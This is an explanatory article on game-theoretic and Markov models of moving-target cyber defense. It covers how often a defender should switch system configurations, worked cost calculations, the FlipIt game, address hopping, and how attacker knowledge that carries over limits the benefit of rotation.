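# Markov game models of moving-target defense: how often to switch configurations, and at what cost

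## What a moving-target defense is and what its models contain

A moving-target defense protects a computer system by changing its configuration over time, so that what an attacker has learnt about it goes out of date. A configuration is a complete working setup, such as a web server with a particular programming language, database and network address. Every change costs the defender something, but an attacker may break in before the next change. The defender therefore has to decide how often to change and what to change to. Since the early 2010s, researchers have studied both decisions with game theory and Markov models, which describe systems that move randomly from one state to another.

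The technique addresses an imbalance between attacker and defender. The attacker needs to find only one exploitable bug, while the defender must ensure that none exists, and a system that never changes gives the attacker plenty of time to look (Jajodia, Ghosh and colleagues, 2013, *Moving Target Defense II*). The defender does not know when the attack will come, and can usually block an exploit only after somebody has discovered it. But an attacker has to probe the system first (reconnaissance) and then prepare an attack that fits what the probing found. If the defender changes the configuration in the meantime, the attack may no longer fit. *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications* cites some practical evidence from penetration tests, in which rotating a service between platforms improved its security and the likelihood of a successful attack fell in proportion to the time between rotations.

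### Configurations, timing and movement

*A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security* (Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2019) describes every moving-target defense by three components, which later papers write as ⟨C, T, M⟩. C is the set of n configurations available to the defender. T is a timing function that determines when the system changes. M is a movement function that takes the history of past configurations and returns the next one. Another survey, *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (2019), presents the same components as the questions of what to move, when to move and how to move.

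*A Game Theoretic Approach to Strategy Generation for Moving Target Defense* (Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a web application that exists in two languages, Python and PHP, and can run on two databases, MySQL and PostgreSQL. C then holds at most four configurations, fewer if some pairing does not work. T might trigger a switch every midnight, and if all four configurations work, M might choose among them with equal probability. Suppose an attacker probes the server on Monday, finds (Python, MySQL), and has an exploit for MySQL ready on Wednesday. If the server has switched to (Python, PostgreSQL) by then, the exploit fails, though an exploit for Python would still have worked.

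So the size of C is by itself a poor measure of how much the defense helps. *Moving Target Defense for Robust Monitoring of Electric Grid Transformers* (2020) describes the limiting case, in which a single attack can cripple every configuration and switching between them adds no robustness. Pratyusa Manadhata's chapter in the volume by Jajodia and colleagues makes a similar point about the attack surface, the parts of a system that an attacker can use to get in or to get data out. The surface shifts only if the defender removes part of it or makes part of it less useful to an attacker. Adding a new feature enlarges the surface without shifting it, since every old attack still works, and even a real shift can make new attacks possible.

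M has to be random, because an attacker with time to watch would eventually learn a fixed rotation. Ballot et al. (2022), in *Reasoning about Moving Target Defense in Attack Modeling Formalisms*, note that in most of the literature the next configuration is drawn uniformly and independently. This is not necessarily optimal, they add, because two successive configurations should expose attack surfaces that are as different as possible. After (Python, MySQL), for example, M should favor (PHP, PostgreSQL).

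In this notation, the defender makes two decisions, where to move and when. Li and Zheng (2019), in *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense*, call these the spatial and temporal decisions, and observe that earlier models had largely ignored the temporal one by assuming that the defender moves at fixed intervals. The two decisions affect each other, because a configuration that takes a month to break can stay in place longer than one that takes a day, and the defender has reason to delay a move with a high switching cost.

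### The quantities in the models

Most of the models use the same few quantities. The figures in the last column are invented for illustration.

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning | Web-server example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching cost | m, or m_ij from configuration i to j | what the defender pays for one change | $1,000 |
| Defense period | τ | time between one change and the next | 24 hours |
| Attack time | ξ | random time the attacker needs to break a configuration | 18 hours, this time |
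| Loss rate | L | the defender's loss per unit of time while the attacker holds the system | $500 an hour |

In one defense period the attacker holds the system for (τ − ξ)⁺, where the raised plus sign means that a negative value counts as zero. Here that is 6 hours, or a quarter of the day, and this fraction is called the exposed share. The loss is 6 × $500 = $3,000, and the cost of the change itself brings the day's total to $4,000. Changing every 12 hours would have cost $2,000 a day and left the attacker no time to finish, since an attack has to start again at each change. Changing every 6 hours would have cost $4,000 again, all of it for switching. Finding the best period takes some calculation because attack times vary; if every attack took exactly 18 hours, the defender would change just before the eighteenth hour. Many models give ξ an exponential distribution with rate λ and mean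 1/λ, so the chance of a break in the next hour is the same however long the attacker has already worked.

The switching cost includes downtime and slower service during the move, which Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020) mention in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games*. It also includes spare capacity, because a defender who switches databases needs the second one installed and synchronized beforehand. Sengupta and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that moving-target defenses often need more hardware than conventional systems. A conversion between two databases can also corrupt records, which somebody then has to repair. The cost depends on the pair of configurations. In the web-server model of Sengupta and colleagues, it is large when the old and new configurations have no technology in common, which conflicts with the advice to make successive configurations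 as different as possible. In *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense*, Li, Shen and Zheng (2020) assign a positive cost, m_ii, even to keeping the same configuration, because their defender still updates the system and takes back control at the end of each period.

When losses and switching costs have different units, such as vulnerability scores and minutes of downtime, a cost weight w puts them on one scale. The choice of w can determine how often the defender should switch configurations.

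### Markov chains and decision processes

A Markov chain is a random sequence of states in which the next state depends only on the present one. Suppose a server running MySQL switches to PostgreSQL with probability 0.7 each night, and when running PostgreSQL switches back with probability 0.4. In the long run, it spends 0.4/(0.7 + 0.4), or about 36%, of its nights on MySQL.

A Markov decision process adds choices and costs to the chain. Suppose configuration A loses 4 a night to attacks, B loses 1, and moving from A to B costs 6. A defender who looks one night ahead stays in A (a cost of 4 against 7), and one who looks three nights ahead moves to B (9 against 12). Over an unlimited future, models often discount each night's cost by a factor β relative to the night before, and here moving has the lower total cost once β exceeds 0.5. Other models instead minimize the average cost per unit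 of time. Li and Zheng prefer the average because patient attackers pursue long-term advantage. If the defender can also choose how long to stay in each state, the model becomes a semi-Markov decision process. The defender might then use A for one night and B for a week, with the cost measured per hour rather than per move.

In the example, the defender moves to B and never leaves, which makes B an absorbing configuration. An attacker who noticed this would put all their effort into B, and the loss would not stay at 1 a night. A decision process treats the attacker as a fixed part of the environment, so the model has to be a game if the attacker is to respond.

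### Commitment, ties and attacker types

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy and the follower responds knowing it. This model suits a defender who has to put a system online before anyone can attack it. The leader may commit to a mixed strategy, which is a set of probabilities over actions rather than a single action.

A defender can reduce its expected loss by committing publicly to a strategy, even though this gives the attacker information. Suppose there are two configurations, A and B, and the attacker must choose an exploit that works against only one of them. A successful attack gains the attacker 4 in either case, but the defender loses 10 in A and 5 in B. If both sides choose at the same moment, in equilibrium the defender plays A half the time, the attacker aims at A a third of the time, and the defender loses 3.33 on average. If the defender instead commits publicly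 to playing A with probability 0.49, the attacker does better aiming at B, and the defender's expected loss drops to 0.51 × 5 = 2.55.

At exactly 0.5 the attacker is indifferent. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that an indifferent attacker chooses what suits the defender, so the attacker aims at B and the loss is 2.5. This assumption is harmless in this example because the defender can get as close to 2.5 as they like by shifting the odds slightly. Sengupta and Kambhampati point out that a strong Stackelberg equilibrium always exists and gives the defender a single value, whereas the pessimistic version, in which ties go against the defender, has no such guarantee.

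Defenders rarely know who is attacking, so Bayesian versions of the game include several attacker types, each with its own skills, payoffs and probability. If 20% of attackers know only MySQL and 80% know only PHP, only the first group threatens a server running (Python, MySQL). Sengupta and colleagues take these probabilities from a domain expert, and concede that relying on the expert's accuracy is a strong assumption.

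### What the attacker is assumed to know

The usual assumption about the attacker's knowledge is close to the worst case. In Li and colleagues' model, the attacker knows the defender's whole policy, which consists of every probability p_ij of moving from configuration i to configuration j and every defense period. At the start of each period, the attacker also learns which configuration has just ended, whether or not the last attack succeeded. The previous configuration determines the length of the current period, so the attacker knows when the next change is due and lacks only the identity of the current configuration.

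The argument for assuming that the attacker knows the defender's policy is that a stealthy attacker who keeps probing would eventually work it out. The assumption also follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that one should design as if the enemy knows the system. The defender knows the distribution of attack times and the probabilities of the attacker types, but gets no reliable signal that a break-in has happened.

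All of the uncertainty created by movement then comes from the probabilities p_ij. If the server switches from MySQL to PostgreSQL with probability 0.7, an attacker who has just seen MySQL can guess PostgreSQL and be right 70% of the time. With a fixed rotation, the attacker can guess right every time. A fixed rotation would still have some value in these models, because each change also makes the attacker start over with a new attack time. That restart is also an assumption, and it favors the defender far more than the others do.

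### From the first collection to the Stackelberg models

Moving-target defense became a distinct subject with the 2011 collection *Moving Target Defense: Creating Asymmetric Uncertainty for Cyber Threats*, edited by Jajodia, Ghosh and colleagues. It covered foundations and ways to vary software, networks and software stacks. Game theory became prominent in the second volume, where Manadhata modeled the choice of attack surface as a two-player stochastic game that trades security against usability.

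The zero-sum dynamic game in *Game-Theoretic Approach to Feedback-Driven Multi-stage Moving Target Defense* (Zhu and Başar, 2013) became the usual point of comparison for later work. As restated in *Strategic Learning for Active, Adaptive, and Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Huang and Zhu, 2019), the system has several layers, each with its own list of configurations and vulnerabilities. The defender picks a configuration and the attacker picks a vulnerability to exploit, neither seeing the other's choice. If the configuration contains that vulnerability, the defender suffers damage D, which is also the attacker's gain; otherwise nothing happens. The solution is a saddle point, a pair of mixed strategies from which neither side can gain by deviating alone.

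In their illustration, one configuration exposes vulnerabilities 1 and 2, and the other exposes 2 and 3. If vulnerabilities 1 and 3 each cause damage of 10 and vulnerability 2 causes damage of 3, a defender who never moves loses 10, while one who mixes evenly between the configurations loses 5 on average. If vulnerability 2 also caused damage of 10, mixing would not reduce the loss.

"Feedback-driven" refers to how the players find their strategies. Neither knows the payoffs in advance, so the defender keeps a running average of the damage suffered under each configuration. After each round, the defender multiplies each configuration's probability by exp(−average damage/ε), where ε is the weight on the switching cost, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If two configurations are equally likely and have average damages of 8 and 2, one update lowers the probability of the more damaging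 one to 27% when ε is 6, but only to about 48% when ε is 60. Huang and Zhu report that the saddle point is a steady state of this learning process.

The switching cost behind the rule is the relative entropy between the old and new probabilities, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It depends on how much the defender changes the probabilities, not on whether the server moves. A defender who chooses between two configurations by tossing a fair coin every hour has a switching cost of zero, even though the server moves in half of those hours. This makes it the wrong measure for a question about downtime. Li and Zheng also object that the game ignores differences in migration cost between configurations, and that the zero-sum assumption fails in many security settings, where the attacker's gain does not equal the defender's loss.

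Evidence developed more slowly. In 2014, Zhuang, DeLoach and Ou wrote in *Towards a Theory of Moving Target Defense* that there was still little research showing that moving-target defenses worked effectively in real systems, and no standard definition of the term.

The Stackelberg models dropped the zero-sum assumption and assigned a cost to each actual change of configuration. In 2017, Sengupta and colleagues added attacker types and a full matrix of switching costs, with the next configuration drawn independently of the current one. Feng and colleagues let the draw depend on the current configuration, and Li and Zheng added the choice of when to switch in 2019. In 2020, Sengupta and Kambhampati combined states with attacker types and had the defender learn the policy by simulation. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026) applies a kind of strategy from the theory of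 repeated games that lets one player impose a fixed linear relation between both players' payoffs.

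## How long to keep a configuration before changing it

Suppose that a defender has already chosen which configurations to use and only has to decide how long to keep each one. Each defense period τ costs the defender m for the change and L for each unit of time that the attacker holds the system, which is (τ − ξ)⁺ for an attack time ξ. The average cost per unit of time is

C(τ) = [m + L·E(τ − ξ)⁺] / τ,

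where E stands for the expected value. Li and Zheng minimize a version of this expression numerically, for many configurations at once. With a single distribution of attack times, a little calculus is enough. The formulas and figures from here up to the discussion of FlipIt are direct calculations of that kind, and do not come from their paper.

The expression assumes that the attacker always works on the right configuration. In Li and Zheng's version, the attacker has to guess, and one who guesses wrong can do no damage until the configuration next changes. An attacker who guesses right a quarter of the time does a quarter of the damage, so L/4 replaces L and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

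### The best period

Let F(τ) be the probability that the attacker needs less than time τ to break in. If the defender keeps a configuration slightly longer than τ, the expected loss during the extra time is L·F(τ) per unit of time, since F(τ) is the probability that the attacker is already inside. Waiting lowers the average cost C(τ) while this rate is below C(τ) and raises it once the rate is above. The best period therefore satisfies L·F(τ) = C(τ).

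For exponential attack times with rate λ, F(τ) is 1 − e^(−λτ) and the expected time under attack, E(τ − ξ)⁺, is τ − (1 − e^(−λτ))/λ. Putting both into the condition and rearranging gives

1 − (1 + λτ)e^(−λτ) = mλ/L.

As τ grows, the left side rises from 0 towards 1 but never reaches 1, so a solution exists only if mλ/L is below 1, or equivalently if m is below L/λ. This is because a change gives the defender at most 1/λ of clean running time on average, and that time is worth L/λ. If a change costs more than this, the defender does better never to change.

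When switching is cheap, the best λτ is small and the left side is close to (λτ)²/2. The best period is then roughly

τ ≈ √(2m/(λL)).

The period grows with the square root of the switching cost, so if that cost quadruples, the defender should wait only twice as long between changes. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the inputs. For example, overestimating the switching cost by 50% lengthens the period by only 22%.

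The table shows the average daily cost for several switching periods, assuming a mean attack time of 10 days, a loss of 1 per day and a switching cost of 1.

| Change every | Switching cost per day | Attack loss per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 3 days | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 5.3 days | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 10 days | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 20 days | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
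| never | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best period is about 5.3 days, at a cost of 0.41 a day. A defender who never changes the configuration loses 1 a day in the long run, because the attacker gets in after ten days on average and stays. Changing daily is slightly worse than never changing. The square-root rule gives 4.5 days, with a cost within about 1% of the minimum. Any period between three and ten days has a cost at most 14% above the minimum, which helps because a defender will rarely know the mean attack time to better than a factor of two.

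The gain from changing configurations becomes small well before the cost of a change, m, reaches its limit of 10. If a change costs 5, the best period is 17 days and the defender saves 19% compared with never changing. If it costs 9, the best period is 39 days and the saving is 2%, which probably doesn't justify running a second configuration.

### How much of the time the attacker holds the system

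Dividing the expected time under attack by the length of the period gives the exposed share. With x = λτ, the period measured in mean attack times, it is

exposed share = 1 − (1 − e^(−x))/x.

| x = λτ | Period if the mean attack time is 10 days | Exposed share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 day | 5% |
| 0.5 | 5 days | 21% |
| 1 | 10 days | 37% |
| 5 | 50 days | 80% |

For short periods, the exposed share is about x/2. A break-in during a short period is about equally likely at any moment, so on average half the period remains. Halving the exposed share therefore takes about twice as many changes.

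To limit the attacker's control to 10% of the time, a defender has to change configurations at intervals of about a fifth of the mean attack time, or every 2.1 days in the worked case. A 1% limit requires intervals of about a fiftieth, or 4.8 hours. Switching every 4.8 hours would cost 5 a day, five times the loss from never changing. That schedule would be the cheapest only if a day of compromise cost about 500 times as much as a change. At the example's prices, a defender who minimizes cost leaves the attacker in control 22% of the time.

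### Attacks that build up in stages

When the time needed to break a configuration is exponentially distributed, the time an attacker has already spent does not shorten the time remaining. The attacker therefore loses nothing when the defender changes a configuration that is not yet broken. Changing configurations evicts an intruder who has already succeeded, but it does not delay the first break. In the worked case, the first break comes after ten days on average, whether the defender changes every hour or never.

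Changing configurations more often reduces the defender's losses entirely by shortening each intrusion, even though the number of separate break-ins goes up. A defender who never changes suffers one break-in, which lasts forever. A defender who changes every 5.3 days suffers one about every 13 days, and the interval approaches ten days as changes become very frequent.

Suppose instead that reconnaissance and exploit preparation are separate steps, each taking an exponentially distributed time with a mean of one day, and that every configuration change sends the attacker back to the beginning. The expected time to the first break is the average time the attacker works in one period between changes, divided by the probability that the period ends in a break. Attackers who keep part of their progress lose less from each change, and modeling them requires a separate model.

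| Defender changes | First break, two stages of one day each | First break, memoryless attack with a mean of two days |
|---|---|---|
| never | 2 days | 2 days |
| daily | 3.4 days | 2 days |
| every 12 hours | 5.4 days | 2 days |
| every 6 hours | 9.3 days | 2 days |
| hourly | 49 days | 2 days |

Both attacks take two days on average against a system that never changes, so a defender who knew only that average could not tell them apart. Frequent changes work against the staged attack because the attacker must complete both stages within a single period. For a short period of τ days, the probability of this is about τ²/2. There are 1/τ periods in a day, so breaks occur at a rate of about τ/2 a day, which goes to zero as the period shortens. The exposed share also falls faster for the staged attack than for the memoryless one. With daily changes, it is 10% for the staged attack and 21% for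 the memoryless one.

This matters most when one break does all the harm. If an intruder copies a customer database in the first hour, evicting them four days later recovers nothing. The loss then depends on whether a break happens at all, so L·E(τ − ξ)⁺ is the wrong measure of it. Over ten days, the memoryless attacker has a 99.3% chance of getting in however often the configuration changes, so the defender might as well save the switching cost. The two-stage attacker's chance is 95% against daily changes, 85% against changes every 12 hours and 18% against hourly changes.

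Changing configurations can also make the first break come sooner. Suppose the attacker already has an exploit for half of the configurations and breaks those in 0.1 days on average, while the other half take 3.9 days on average. The overall mean is again two days. But if the defender draws a new configuration at random every day, the first break comes after 0.8 days on average, because each draw is another chance to land on a configuration that is easy to break. A defender running a hard configuration should keep it, at least until the attacker has made some progress on it.

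### FlipIt: when attacking also costs something

The cost formula treats attacks as free, so the attacker never gives up. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) gives both sides' moves a cost. It models well-funded intruders who take over a system completely and stay hidden, and the defender must decide when to reset the system without knowing whether it is compromised.

A defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a server or a password. Either can move at any time to take control immediately, at a cost of k₀ for the defender or k₁ for the attacker. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who held the resource only by moving. Each player's benefit is the fraction of time they are in control minus their average move cost per unit of time, so a move that costs 5 cancels out the benefit of five time units of control.

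Unlike in the model above, a takeover is instantaneous, so the gap between the attacker's moves takes the place of the attack time. The defender also recovers the same system instead of moving to a different one, which is why Li and Zheng hold that studies in this line do not directly settle the timing of a moving-target defense.

In the simplest version, both players move at fixed intervals from a random starting point. The defender makes r₀ moves per unit of time, and the attacker makes r₁. Theorem 1 gives the Nash equilibria, in which neither player gains by changing their own rate, and its proof gives the benefits.

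| Move costs | r₀ | r₁ | Defender's benefit | Attacker's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₀ < k₁ | 1/(2k₁) | k₀/(2k₁²) | 1 − k₀/k₁ | 0 |
| k₀ = k₁ | 1/(2k₀) | 1/(2k₀) | 0 | 0 |
| k₀ > k₁ | k₁/(2k₀²) | 1/(2k₀) | 0 | 1 − k₁/k₀ |

With move costs of k₀ = 1 for the defender and k₁ = 1.5 for the attacker, the defender moves every 3 time units and the attacker every 4.5. The defender controls the resource two thirds of the time, and its moves cost an average of one third per time unit, which leaves a net benefit of one third. The attacker controls the resource for the remaining third of the time, but its moves also cost one third per time unit, so its net benefit is zero.

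Against an attacker who moves r₁ times per unit of time, the defender's best period is √(2k₀/r₁) if r₁ is below 1/(2k₀). This is the square-root rule with L = 1, and here it is exact. Against a faster attacker, the defender does best to give up, because a reset gains less than k₀ of control on average. This is the same reason for giving up as in the condition m < L/λ.

In a renewal strategy, a player draws the gaps between moves independently from one distribution. By Theorem 4, moving at fixed intervals from a random start gives a player a strictly higher benefit than any such strategy with the same average rate, whatever renewal or periodic strategy the opponent uses. The theorem excludes distributions whose gaps are all multiples of a single number. Irregular gaps waste moves because some resets come too soon after the last one, while other gaps run long.

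Publicly committing to a rate helps the defender, as it did in the Stackelberg example with two configurations. Theorem 5 covers a periodic game in which the attacker knows the defender's rate and plays the best response. If k₁ is at least (4 − √12)k₀, or about 0.54k₀, the defender should move just faster than 1/(2k₁). The attacker then cannot recover the cost of a move and stops playing, and the defender's benefit approaches 1 − k₀/(2k₁). With k₀ = 1 and k₁ = 1.5, this is two thirds, twice the equilibrium benefit at practically the same rate. If k₁ is below that threshold, the defender's best rate is k₁/(8k₀²) and the attacker's is 1/(4k₀). The defender's benefit is then k₁/(8k₀), and the attacker's is 1 − k₁/(2k₀).

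All of this changes if the attacker can learn when the last reset happened. A thief with a stolen password can find out by trying to log in from time to time. If the defender resets at fixed intervals, an attacker who learns the time of the last reset on each move will strike immediately after every reset and hold the resource almost all the time. The defender's benefit is then negative unless they reset more often than once every k₁ time units, which drives the attacker out.

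The remedy is to make the gaps exponential, so that the time since the last reset tells the attacker nothing about the next one. Let ν be the defender's rate. By Theorem 6, the attacker's best reply is then to move at some fixed period δ or not to play. Theorem 7 gives the period. If ν is below 1/k₁, it solves

e^(−νδ)(1 + νδ) = 1 − νk₁,

and if ν is 1/k₁ or more, the attacker does best not to play at all. This is the best-period equation from earlier in the section with the players exchanged. The attacker now takes the system back at regular intervals, the defender recovers it at random moments, and k₁ stands in for m, with L = 1.

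Theorem 8 gives the defender's best ν. If k₀ is below 0.854k₁, the best ν is 1/k₁, the attacker stays out, and the defender's benefit is 1 − k₀/k₁. Otherwise, the best ν is [1 − (1 + z)e^(−z)]/k₁, where z solves k₀/k₁ = (e^z − 1 − z)/z³, and the attacker's period is z/ν. The theorem states that this solution is unique, but the proof has two solutions and uses the smaller. With equal move costs, z is about 0.62, the defender's benefit is 0.13, and the attacker's is 0.54.

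The defender can improve on exponential gaps, too, by waiting a fixed time after each reset before the random gap begins. In simulations by van Dijk and colleagues, suitable waiting times raised the defender's benefit by 15% to 140%. For example, when the attacker's moves cost 1.25 times the defender's, the benefit rose from 0.20 to 0.475. Van Dijk and colleagues leave open which renewal strategy is best against such an attacker.

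The harm from a predictable timetable depends on how long an attack takes. In Li and Zheng's model, the attacker knows exactly when the next change is due, but this does little harm because every attack still takes a time ξ after each change. In FlipIt, an attack takes no time, and the same knowledge is ruinous for the defender. A defender can probably change configurations on a fixed schedule if its systems take weeks to break, but not if attackers already have a working exploit.

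Driving the attacker out works only if every takeover takes substantial effort, and an attacker who reuses the same exploit after each reset needs almost none. As k₁ approaches zero, the rate at which the defender would need to move grows without limit. Van Dijk and colleagues advise making the defender's moves take much less effort than the attacker's, for example by running servers as virtual machines that can be rebuilt from a clean image. The later *FlipThem* extends the game from one resource to several, and *A Moving Target Defense Game with Random Searching Time* gives the attacker a random search time and lets the defender choose where to move as well as when.

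### The probability of a first break

FlipIt measures time in control, so it suits a defender whose losses accumulate. In *Markov Modeling of Moving Target Defense Games*, Maleki, Valizadeh and colleagues (2016) instead study when the attacker first wins. They consider this the most important question to settle first because an attacker in a winning position can launch a successful attack.

Their game is a Markov chain with states 0 to k and a transition matrix M that covers both sides' moves. It starts in state 0, and the attacker wins on entering state k. Let π be a stationary distribution of the chain, meaning that one more step leaves it unchanged (πM = π). By Theorem 1, if state 0 is the worst starting point for the attacker, the probability that the attacker wins within the first T steps is at most T·π(k).

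To prove this, we give the attacker the advantage of starting in a state drawn from π. The chance of being in state k is then π(k) at every step, so the expected number of steps spent there is T·π(k). The probability of being in state k at least once is at most this expected number.

Maleki and colleagues define the security capacity of a defense as c = −log₂ π(k). For any s and t that add up to c, the attacker's probability of winning within 2^t steps is at most 2^(−s). With a capacity of 20 bits, for example, the attacker has at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning within a thousand steps.

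Theorem 2 bounds the attacker's probability of winning in terms of money spent instead of time. Under the same conditions, if the attacker's expected cost per step is g, the probability of winning while spending at most C is no more than C·π(k)/g.

The main example is address hopping, in which a host hides at one of N network addresses. In each step the defender moves the host to a random address with probability d, or the attacker probes one address with probability a, or nothing happens. By probing in a fixed order, the attacker never tries the same address twice between two moves of the host, at least until the whole list is used up. The stationary probability of the winning state is

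π(win) = [1 − (a/(a + d))^N] · a/(dN).

Suppose there are 1,000 addresses, the attacker probes in half of the steps, and the defender moves in one step out of a hundred. Then π(win) is 0.05, so by the theorem the attacker's chance of winning within ten steps is at most 50%. The true chance is about 0.5%, a hundredth of the bound, because the attacker makes five probes on average and each has about a one in a thousand chance of success.

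The gap arises because π(win) is the same as the exposed share. It counts every step that the attacker spends in control, and an intruder who finds the host keeps it for 1/d steps on average, or 100 here. Maleki and colleagues write in a footnote that their bound is close to the true probability when T·π(k) is small, partly because repeated visits to the winning state are rare. Repeated visits are common in this example because each step of a long stay counts as a visit.

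The capacity can overstate the benefit of extra hopping. Doubling d halves π(win) and adds one bit of capacity, but it hardly delays the first hit. If the host never moves, a sweep finds it after about 500 probes on average. If the host moves before every probe, the attacker needs 1,000. Searching for one address is close to a memoryless attack, so hopping can at most double the search. The rest of the improvement in π(win) comes from evicting the attacker sooner.

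The result is very different when the attacker has to know several locations at once. In Maleki and colleagues' second example, K targets hide among N locations, the attacker needs to know k of them at the same time, and each move by the defender relocates one target at random. They show that π(k) is at most

[aK(K − k + 1) / (d(N − k + 1))]^k,

so the capacity grows in proportion to k. Here the first break moves as well. Take three targets, all of which the attacker must find, with 1,000 locations and a probe in half of the steps. From their transition probabilities, the expected time to a win is about 3,700 steps if the targets never move, 49,000 if the defender moves one in a hundredth of the steps, and 3.1 million if the defender does so in a tenth of them. Every relocation can undo a find, which makes this a staged attack like the two-day example, only with more to lose at each change.

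Maleki and colleagues also combine several defenses in layers. The attacker can play in a layer only while holding the winning state of the layer below. Number the layers from 0 to f, and let q_j be the probability that the chain leaves the winning state k_j of layer j in one step, which has to be positive. Theorem 3 again requires that state 0 is the attacker's worst starting point in every layer. The probability of winning the whole game within T steps is then at most

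T · π₀(k₀) · [π₁(k₁)/q₁] · … · [π_f(k_f)/q_f].

The capacities of the layers add up, minus a correction for how long the attacker can hold each one. In a toy simulation with three identical layers, the attacker needed 24 steps on average to win a single layer and 14,257 to win all three. The theorem guarantees a combined capacity of about 8 bits, which gives no assurance beyond roughly 250 steps. Maleki and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is much weaker than the simulation result and leave a sharper one to future work.

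## What changes when the attacker keeps what was learnt

The calculations so far assume that the attacker must start again after every configuration change. In Li and Zheng's model, the time an attack takes is independent of earlier attacks, so a configuration that the attacker broke last week takes just as long to break, on average, when it returns. This holds even if the defender restores the system to the configuration it already had. Li and colleagues make the same assumption for every combination of attack method and configuration.

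Whether this is reasonable depends on what the attacker has learnt. A stolen password stops working after a reset, but an exploit for a bug in one version of MySQL works again as soon as the server returns to that version, and running it a second time may take seconds. Retained knowledge is attack progress that still works when an old configuration returns. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a language model's safeguards, pose the same problem when they still work after an update.

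### Guessing a secret that changes

The attacker keeps very little if each change replaces one random secret with another. In the address-hopping example, moving the host before every probe only doubled the search. The same limit holds for any secret with n equally likely values that the attacker tries one at a time. The attacker needs an average of (n + 1)/2 guesses if the secret never changes, and n if the defender redraws it after every guess, because earlier failures then rule nothing out.

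In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) derived this bound for a defense that loads a program's code at a random place in memory. An attacker often needs to know where a particular library of functions is, but on the 32-bit Linux machines the team studied, the library had only 65,536 possible positions. The team added a known type of bug to an Apache web server and attacked it. Each wrong guess crashed one of the server's processes, and the server replaced it with one that had the same memory layout. In ten trials the attack took 216 seconds on average. A fresh layout after every crash would have raised this to about seven minutes.

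Occasional redraws provide almost all of this small gain. If the defender redraws the secret after every k guesses, a short calculation gives an average of n − (k − 1)/2 guesses. Redrawing once every n/10 guesses already brings the average to about 95% of its maximum, so redrawing more often adds little. Adding possible values for the secret slows the attacker much more. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 random bits available, and searching that many values at the speed of their attack would take more than a century. They do note one advantage of frequent redraws, which is that a layout leaked some other way is useful to the attacker only until the next redraw.

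*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) repeats the bound and compares guessing with other attacks on a randomized program. Redrawing has no effect on an exploit that does not depend on what the defender randomizes. For example, rearranging a web server's memory does not stop SQL injection, in which the attacker hides database commands in an ordinary input. Redrawing is also useless if the attacker can make the program apply its own secret transformation to the attack.

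The result is very different when the attacker can find the secret one piece at a time. Evans and colleagues give the example of a four-byte key that scrambles a program's instructions. Each byte has 256 possible values and the attacker can tell when a byte is right, so 1,024 probes are always enough against a fixed key. If the defender redraws the key every 100 probes, the attacker must find all four bytes within 100 probes or start again. The averages below come from a direct calculation with their assumptions, and the times assume 150 probes a second, roughly the speed of the attack on Apache.

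| Defender redraws the key | Average number of probes | Time at 150 probes a second |
|---|---|---|
| never | 514 | 3 seconds |
| every 100 probes | 110,000 | 12 minutes |
| every 25 probes | 8.5 million | 16 hours |
| every 4 probes | 17 billion | 3.6 years |

Evans and colleagues consider redrawing the key every 50 or 100 probes ineffective, and at these speeds they are right, even though it increases the attacker's work more than two hundredfold. They report that changing such a key every 100 milliseconds slowed the program by 14% on average. At 150 probes a second, that allows 15 probes per key and would hold off the attacker for three or four days. As in the two-stage attack of the previous section, this effect requires each change to make the attacker's partial progress useless. Changing a random key does this because the old value almost never comes back.

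### Rotating a fixed set of configurations

A defender who switches between databases or operating systems usually has only a few of them, and has to use each one again. Suppose there are n stored configurations, each in use for an equal share of the time. The attacker works only on the one in use and keeps all progress. By time t, the attacker has spent t/n on each configuration. With exponential attack times of rate λ, the expected share of broken configurations is therefore

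1 − e^(−λt/n).

The switching frequency does not appear in this formula. If a defender divides 40 days equally among four configurations, each with a mean attack time of 10 days, then each is in use for 10 days, whether in one stretch or in 240 separate hours. By the end, the attacker has broken 63% of them on average. The table compares this defender with one who never changes the configuration and one who brings in a completely new configuration every day.

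| Day | Attacker holds the system: one configuration, never changed | Four configurations in rotation | A new configuration every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 22% | 5% |
| 40 | 98% | 63% | 5% |
| 90 | over 99% | 89% | 5% |

If attack times started afresh after every change, the last column would apply to daily rotation among the four configurations, and the exposed share would stay at 5% indefinitely. But when the attacker keeps what was learnt about each configuration, rotating among four only makes the attacker's progress four times slower.

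Each configuration runs for an average of ten days before the attacker breaks it, so four configurations give the defender an average of forty clean days in total. Switching more often changes when the defender uses those days but does not add to them. Over the first 40 days, the attacker holds the system 37% of the time under any schedule that uses the four configurations equally. Daily rotation needs 39 switches in that period, while using each configuration once for ten days needs three and protects the system just as well.

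Lasting protection requires new configurations. The best-period formula still works for a defender who never reuses a configuration, provided that m includes the cost of building the next one. In the earlier example, changing stopped being worthwhile once m reached 10. If a switch costs 1 and developing a replacement costs 9, m is 10 and the defender does best never to change. Repairing an idle configuration works as well as building a new one if the repair removes the bug the attacker was using, but an ordinary update may leave that bug in place.

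Retained knowledge also removes most of the benefit of frequent changes against multi-stage attacks. In the earlier example with one day of reconnaissance and one day of exploit preparation, hourly changes delayed the first break from 2 days to 49 days. If the defender instead rotates hourly among four stored configurations and the attacker keeps the results of each finished stage, the first break comes after about 3.2 days.

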